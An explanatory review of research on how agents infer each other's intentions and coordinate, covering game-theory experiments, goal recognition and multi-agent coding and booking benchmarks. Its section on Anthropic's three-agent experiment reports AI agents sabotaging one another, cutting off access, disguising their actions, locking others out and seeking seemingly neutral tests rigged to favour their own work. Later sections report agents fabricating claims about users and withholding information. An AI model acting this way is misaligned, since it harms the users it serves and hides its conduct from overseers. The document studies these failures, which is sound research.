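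| Benefit to the partner | Intentions visible | Intentions hidden | No accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 60% | 32% | 49% |
| 8 points | 75% | 59% | 78% |

When players could see their partners' intentions, they cooperated about as much as they did without accidents, or more. When a partner's intention and move differed, 82% of players' next choices matched the intention. Some comparison groups came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned everyone to a condition, but the differences are large.

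When the benefit of cooperating was low, about 15% of people punished accidental defections like deliberate ones. Knowing that a defection was accidental therefore doesn't guarantee leniency. When the benefit was high, about 19% were tolerant, and retaliated only if the partner had both meant to defect and done so. People didn't learn to ignore accidents with experience.

Hiding intentions also changed which strategies did well. With the low benefit, always defecting earned the highest expected score when intentions were hidden, but did worse than most of the cooperative strategies when intentions were visible. Hostile players can benefit when observers can't tell accidents from attacks.

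Software agents can seldom observe each other's intentions directly, but exchanging messages may partly make up for this. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), language-model agents with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after 22% of mutual defections when they could exchange messages, compared with 9% when they couldn't.

### What charity costs

Forgiving one defection usually loses few points. Suppose 20 rounds remain, with no more accidents, and the partner either plays tit for tat or always defects. If the partner plays tit for tat and defected by accident, the observer earns 60 points over those rounds by forgiving it, but 50 if the two take turns retaliating. If the partner always defects, forgiving it once loses the observer 1 point, because the observer scores 0 instead of 1 in the next round. Forgiving is therefore worthwhile if the probability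 of an accident is above 1 in 11, so an observer may do best to forgive even a defection it considers probably deliberate.

A partner that knows about this policy can make it lose many more points. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that plays like tit for tat but occasionally defects on purpose, and their program can't distinguish these defections from noise. Each time the hypocrite defects against a cooperating partner, it gains 2 points and the partner loses 3. Twenty such defections in a game of 200 rounds would lose the partner 60 points. An observer can detect them only if it knows how often accidents should happen and notices that there are too many apparent accidents.

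A charitable agent can also miss a chance to profit. Mahadew and Shock found that both of their agents learned to exploit Pavlov, but the one that inferred intentions was slower to do so and scored slightly less. The right amount of forgiveness therefore depends on how common hostile partners are, and a designer who tests an agent only with well-meaning partners will tend to make it too trusting.

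### Three agents with incompatible instructions

An agent may also interfere with another because their instructions conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described an experiment on this, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. All three had to convert the same Python program on a fourth machine, but each into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

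All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the other agents' work, for example by cutting off access, shutting down competing programs and disguising what they were doing. Each attack gave the other agents more reason to expect further attacks.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed on a truce; or the conflict was still going on at the end. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most conflicts ended within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes.

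That figure describes only how Mythos 5's episodes ended. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

The conflict stopped when agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these episodes, they left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The losers accepted the result, which meant abandoning their own users' instructions.

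### Misunderstanding or real conflict

The agents misread each other's motives, at least at first. Each had been ordered to convert the program to a different language, and undoing the others' work was a side effect. In their theory of intention, Rao and Georgeff warn against treating a side effect as the purpose of an action. But understanding this would not have made the three orders compatible, since the program could not end up in three languages. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two tit-for-tat players can return to full cooperation as soon as they recognise an accident.

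Some of the agents' behaviour looks more like competition than misunderstanding. Two agents had a reasonable idea of what the others were doing and still looked for ways to win. One, a Mythos Preview agent, acknowledged that the others might be real colleagues but considered locking them out, weighing this against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable. The other, which was working in Rust in one of the contests, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

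The link between recognition and peace doesn't settle the question either. Models that are better at understanding other agents may also be better at negotiating or more willing to stop and ask a human. And after the first act of sabotage, the belief that the others are hostile is partly true. Using three copies of one model may also have made matters worse, because all three were likely to make the same mistake. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma adopted the same strategy and all defected at once, even though they could communicate.

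The most useful control would keep the three incompatible orders but tell every agent at the start that the others exist and what their instructions are. This notice should state only those facts, because a request to cooperate could itself cause any improvement. Another control would give the agents compatible goals but still not tell them about each other. For example, each could convert a different part of the program into the same language, using some shared files that they might overwrite by accident.

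| | Agents don't know about each other | Agents know each other's instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Incompatible orders** | Anthropic's experiment | Shows how much sabotage remains without the misunderstanding |
| **Compatible orders** | Shows how much sabotage occurs without a real conflict | Gives a baseline |

Suppose 60% of episodes in the original condition involved sabotage, and this fell to 20% when the agents knew each other's instructions. Ignorance of those instructions would then account for 40 percentage points, and the remaining 20 would need another explanation, such as the agents' conflicting goals. If compatible orders produced almost no sabotage even among agents that didn't know about each other, misreading motives would be dangerous mainly when the agents' orders also conflicted. The researchers should also record what each agent believes about the others before the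 first act of sabotage, when believing them hostile is still clearly a mistake.

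## Whether talking, asking and acting clearly prevent the errors

If agents conflict because they don't know each other's instructions, the obvious remedy is to share those instructions. Researchers have also tried to make goals easier to infer, by making the partner's behaviour clearer or letting the observer gather evidence. Others design tasks so that agents need to know little about each other. Even when one of these methods gives the observer a correct belief about its partner, it can still fail, because the belief helps only if the observer acts on it.

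### Acting clearly

In 2013, Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished legible from predictable motion in robots. Motion is predictable if an observer who already knows the goal would expect it. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the first part of the movement.

Suppose the partner is on an open floor with two shelves four rows ahead, one two columns to the left and the other two columns to the right. It moves one cell at a time, forwards, backwards or sideways, so each shelf is six steps away. The observer assumes β = 1 and considers both shelves equally likely. If the partner wants the left shelf but walks straight ahead first, each of its first four steps brings it one step closer to both shelves, so the posterior stays at 0.5. If it steps left first, the posterior for the left shelf is 0.881 after one step. Both routes take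 six steps, but stepping left first lets the observer start preparing four steps sooner.

If a partner always walks straight ahead and turns at the end, anyone who knows its goal and its habit can predict every step. Its movement is still illegible for the first four steps, because an observer who doesn't know the goal can't infer it from them.

Legible motion often takes extra effort. A robot arm reaching for one of two neighbouring cups would normally move in a straight line, but it reveals its goal sooner if it swings wide of the wrong cup. The moving agent also has to know which goals the observer is considering. A cook that swings wide to show it wants the left shelf may seem to be heading for a sink on the left wall.

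### Looking and asking

An observer that can choose where to look doesn't have to wait for its partner to take a step that reveals its goal. In an example from *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, the observer can place one monitor, which detects only whether the partner passes through a particular cell. A cell on the best route to both goals is a poor choice because the partner will almost certainly pass through it whichever goal it has. Suppose instead that the partner passes through a cell with probability 0.9 if it wants the first goal and 0.1 if it wants the second. With equal priors, detecting the partner raises the probability of the first goal from 0.5 to 0.9. Not detecting it is equally informative and lowers the probability to 0.1.

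The method in the paper keeps a probability for each combination of the partner's position and goal, since the observer often can't see where the partner is. It chooses the observer's next move by simulating many possible futures and looking for moves that will reduce the uncertainty. In grid tests, updating these joint probabilities worked significantly better than passive recognition, and choosing moves by simulation worked about as well as a strong rule designed for that grid. However, the observer had no other work to do. An observer that also has to cook must weigh what it could learn against the time it would lose.

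Asking also takes time. In the corridor, a truthful answer lets the observer score 10. Before the partner moves, waiting is worth 7, so asking is worthwhile if the time it takes lowers the score by less than 3 points. After the partner's first step, preparing vegetables is already worth 8.8, so the answer adds 1.2, and after the second step it adds 0.2. The observer should therefore ask early or not at all, as long as its list of goals is complete.

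If the list of possible goals may be incomplete, an open question such as "what are you doing?" can be much more useful. The answer can reveal that the partner is on its way to mop up a spill. An observer that considers only the board and the rack can't infer this, however many steps it watches.

### Changing the kitchen and hedging

Designers can also arrange the environment so that partners reveal their goals early. Sarah Keren and colleagues introduced this approach in 2014 as goal recognition design. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the largest number of steps a partner can take along a shortest route before the route fits only one goal. On the open floor, this number is four. If someone parks a cart in the cell directly ahead of the partner, the partner has to step left or right first, which reduces the number to zero without lengthening either route.

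According to *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Gall, Ruml and Keren extended this idea in 2021 to observers that change the environment while the partner acts. Both versions need a list of possible goals, and the guarantee about distinctiveness holds only for partners who take shortest routes.

When the goal remains unclear, an observer can choose help that is useful under several goals. Alan Fern and colleagues (2014) developed this approach for assistants. The assistant treats the partner's goal as a hidden part of the state and chooses actions by their expected value over the possible goals. Suppose the observer in the corridor can bring a tray with both vegetables and soup, which scores 8 whether the partner wants the board or the rack. The tray is better than waiting at the start, and the observer should switch to vegetables only when the board's probability exceeds 0.8. But hedging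 between the listed goals doesn't protect against a missing one. If the partner wants to mop the floor, the tray is worthless, while waiting still scores 7.

Tests of model fit can detect some missing goals. Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy proposed such a test in 2015, using the comparison of real and simulated actions described earlier. A simpler test for the corridor would count steps in the wrong direction. At β = 1, a partner heading for the board steps away from it 12% of the time. Suppose the partner walks four steps to the spill and then mops by moving back and forth eight times. Four of its 12 steps have gone the wrong way. If it wanted the board, the chance of four or more wrong steps would be 4.5%. An observer using the usual 5% threshold would reject its model and could then wait or ask.

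The adaptive theory-of-mind agent similarly checks which of its predictions came true, but it can only switch to another model on its list. A test of fit can reject every model on the list, but it can't supply a better one. If the observer repeats the test after every step, it needs a stricter threshold, or it will eventually reject a correct model by chance.

### What an instruction adds

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a spoken instruction adds to what an observer can infer from actions. The 120 participants watched a human and a robot work together in a grid to reach one of four coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Half of the participants also saw an instruction that the human gave at the start.

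In one scene, the human asks the robot to unlock the blue door. The human can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door, so the human probably wants the yellow or the blue gem. Ying and colleagues built an inverse-planning model that makes the same inference. It uses GPT-3, an early language model, to estimate how likely each instruction would be under each plan. The table shows the average probability that people and the model gave to the true goal.

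| Point in the scene | People, with instruction | People, without | Model, with instruction | Model, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| End | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The instruction more than doubled the probability of the true goal at the start, but people still needed to see the later actions before they were confident. By the end, they did almost as well without the instruction. Talking therefore helps most when the observer has to act early.

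The participants only had to watch and judge. The model also treats the human and the robot as a single agent with one plan, so it can't represent a robot that hears a request and carries on with something else. Experiments have since shown that language-model agents often do this.

### Two programmers who talk

In CooperBench, the coding test described earlier, two agents each add one feature to the same program. Khatua and colleagues based CooperBench's 652 tasks on 12 open-source libraries. Neither agent sees the other's assignment or code, but they can exchange messages at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. Each task has a solution that includes both features, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions for the separate features conflict.

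The leading models succeeded about half as often in pairs as alone. Letting the agents message each other made no statistically significant difference to the success rate of any of the five models tested, although the agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Messages reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs that began with a message about an agent's plan and in 52% of other runs. Runs without conflicts also contained more references to specific files and line numbers. Both of these patterns are correlations, so pairs that were already doing well may have planned earlier.

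Khatua and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what the code should do. In one task, two agents divided up the lines to edit but never discussed which parameter values to use. Their changes merged cleanly, but the program still failed.

In many failures, however, the agents had discussed what mattered. Khatua and colleagues found that the most common cause was one agent ignoring work its partner had clearly explained. For example, agent A said it would call a function B was writing, and B said where it would put the function. A then wrote its code as though the function wouldn't be there. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner that adding both agents' work to one branch would create a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including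 the first agent's part, and then did so.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to this. Language models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, and an agent in CooperBench can't check what its partner says about code in a separate workspace. If this explanation is right, agents should do better when they can see each other's code.

### Newer models and shared code

In May 2026, the CooperBench project tested this with a newer model, GPT-5.5, on about 50 tasks (CooperBench, 2026). One agent working alone succeeded in 51% of tasks, a higher rate than GPT-5's, but two agents without access to each other's code still succeeded only about half as often, in 27%. When the two could share code through git, a standard tool for combining programmers' changes, they succeeded in 56%.

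The improvement from 27% to 56% is probably real, but smaller differences in these tests may not be. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) estimates that differences of up to about 15 points between coordination set-ups can be noise. The project's own results also vary. Another report gives 50% for the same arrangement with shared git, and a different agent program achieved 42%.

Results on the full benchmark are more reliable. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also checked the benchmark for faulty tests and excluded 183 of the 652 tasks, mostly because the tests required something the instructions didn't specify. For example, one task asked for support for two file formats, but its tests required a third. The table shows GPT-5.5's success rates before and after this audit.

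| Arrangement | All 652 tasks | 469 tasks left after the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two peers with shared git | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| A lead and a member | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Faulty tests lowered every score, but they don't explain why peers did worse than a single agent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a larger gap on 47 of the valid tasks, where a single agent succeeded on 26 and two peers succeeded on 13.

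Sharing code also led to a new error. CooperBench (2026) found that in 32% of tasks, peers with shared git submitted identical code. They had copied each other's changes and lost track of their own work, until only one of the two features was left.

A lead did better because it was responsible for combining both features. It had to resolve conflicts in most tasks and typically worked for about two minutes after the other agent finished. The kind of communication also mattered. On a subset of about 50 tasks, a team with a lead solved 31 of 50 with all its tools, 15 of 46 without a shared scratchpad, and 35 of 50 without a formal system for sending requests and replies.

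Whether working in a team helps a model may depend on how well the model does alone. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents separate roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from working in a team, while the stronger Opus 4.7 gained only 2. Two other models that did well alone lost 4 to 6 points.

### Agents that serve different people

In CooperBench, both agents want the merged program to pass all the tests. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person and compete for something the users share. They compared teams with a coordinator, a single agent that receives everyone's requests. Their 77 scenarios cover four environments, three of which make up a benchmark called MAMUBench:

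- researchers share a budget for running AI jobs overnight;
- programmers share a queue for getting changes into a release (the environment outside MAMUBench);
- urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so someone else's appointment has to move;
- groups of friends or travellers share a food order or a booking.

The table shows results for teams that could send messages. The scores for the budget and the queue are percentages of the best achievable value. In the clinic, an episode succeeds if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one.

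| Environment | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Release queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the shared orders and bookings, coordinators honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. A coordinator doesn't have to coordinate with other agents, and it also has the advantage of starting with every user's request in one place.

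The effect of messaging depended on the environment. Without messages, teams working with the job budget achieved only 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did 11.5 points better when they couldn't message each other. They could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, which may have given them most of what they needed. *CoCoBench* (2026) found that communication generally helped agents in simulated physical tasks, but only partly made up for the loss of a shared view.

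Agents also made claims about people that their available information didn't support. Paliskara and colleagues counted these claims as fabricated and found at least one in 58% of Opus 5 team episodes and 53% of Sonnet 5 team episodes in the shared orders and bookings. Opus 5 judged which claims were fabricated, including those made by its own teams, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. The study also doesn't establish that the fabrications lowered the teams' scores. Still, an observer that believes whatever its partner says about a user could pick up a misattribution it wouldn't have made by watching.

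#### Different problems, different fixes

The remedy that worked best depended on what had gone wrong:

- **Job budget:** In large teams, most agents never acted. From four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. An added lead with instructions to rank jobs by value raised scores above the coordinator's in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of 16.
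- **Release queue:** Teams rarely put the most valuable changes first. When a lead and all the agents knew the priority order, and the lead dropped the last change, teams reached 97% of the best value.
- **Clinic:** Agents often offered patients a later appointment or other advice. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish booking before ending the call raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5.
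- **Orders and bookings:** Agents often checked out before reading their messages. Appointing one agent to check out didn't help. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

The comparison with the coordinator unfairly favors the improved teams, because Paliskara and colleagues gave the new instructions only to the teams. The researchers also chose each fix after studying the failures in that environment, so a designer facing a new task wouldn't know in advance which fix to use.

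### Rules and schedules instead of understanding

Supporters of better task design argue that agents shouldn't need to understand each other so well. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. Before the agents start, a planner divides the work so that concurrent agents edit separate parts of the program. It also orders the merges so that an agent changing a shared interface finishes before the agents that use it. This works only if the planner knows which parts each agent will need and the agents stay within them.

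Work is hard to split into independent pieces when features overlap. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tried to split 14 closely connected tasks this way, and 12 of the resulting merges conflicted. The planner would have needed to know which lines the agents would change before they wrote the code.

In CooperBench, agents succeeded more often when they worked one after the other. In the most effective version, the first agent writes a small program that checks its feature, and the second agent must keep that check passing while it adds its own feature. On tasks where the second agent often broke the first one's work, this raised the number of successes from 5 to 8 out of 14. On two other sets of tasks, it lowered the number of successes by one. These were small, single runs, but they suggest that a check helps with the failure it targets and adds unnecessary work elsewhere.

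Du and colleagues compared telling agents a rule with enforcing it. In their system, Relic, agents propose rules after repeated problems, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. Once the group approves a rule, the software can enforce it. The researchers then gave new agents the rules that earlier teams had made. The new agents' correctness score was 25% with no rules, 35% when they could read the rules, and 41% when the software also enforced them.

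### When stating a goal is enough

Telling the observer a goal is enough when the right response is obvious and the observer is still free to choose it. In the corridor, a partner that says it is going to the board gives the observer everything it needs. But if the observer is already carrying soup, it also has to put the soup down and fetch vegetables. In a programming task, it may have to redesign code that it has nearly finished. Joint-intention theory gives the speaker a duty to inform and assumes that a listener who believes the message will adjust its commitments. The agents that reached truces in Anthropic's experiment had to give up their own orders to do so.

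Paliskara and colleagues' shared orders and bookings show how much can go wrong after someone has stated a request. Across four models, the request had gone to the agent making the order in 94–99% of completed episodes. Because of delays in delivery, it was in that agent's context, the text the model could read, in only 47–67%. When it was there, the final order honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% otherwise. If we take the middle of each range, the overall rate is

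0.57 · 0.62 + 0.43 · 0.275 = 0.47.

If every agent had the request in its context, and having it there caused the whole difference, the rate would rise to 0.62, and 38% of requests would still fail. Similarly, in the clinic, when Opus 5 teams failed patients whose information arrived in several calls, the agent handling the case already had all the relevant facts 57% of the time.

Some agents may also choose not to help even when they understand. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 pieces of private reasoning from agents in a task where they lost nothing by sharing information. Some models that cooperated poorly treated information as something to bargain with. A model's written reasoning may not show why it actually made its choices, but if it withheld information deliberately, clearer messages would do little to help.

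An experiment could separate failures to understand a message from failures to act on it. Two agents would work on connected parts of a program, and halfway through, one would change a function that the other relies on. Researchers would then continue the same run in five ways:

1. The listener gets no message.
2. It gets an accurate message about its partner's new plan.
3. It gets the message and must revise its own plan in writing before continuing.
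4. It must revise its plan but gets no message.
5. It gets the message together with a correct revised plan.

Researchers could copy the listener just after the message arrives and ask the copy what its partner is doing. The original would continue without seeing the question, because the question might prompt it to think about its partner. Researchers should also include tasks in which the partner's change doesn't affect the listener's work, to measure how often the extra step makes an agent abandon a good plan.

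If the copies answer wrongly, the message needs to be clearer or the agent needs to be better at understanding it. If the copies answer correctly but the originals succeed only when they are required to revise their plans, agents need a prompt to update. The fourth condition shows whether extra planning alone would have been enough. If success rises only when researchers supply the new plan, the agents know what their partner is doing but can't work out how to respond.
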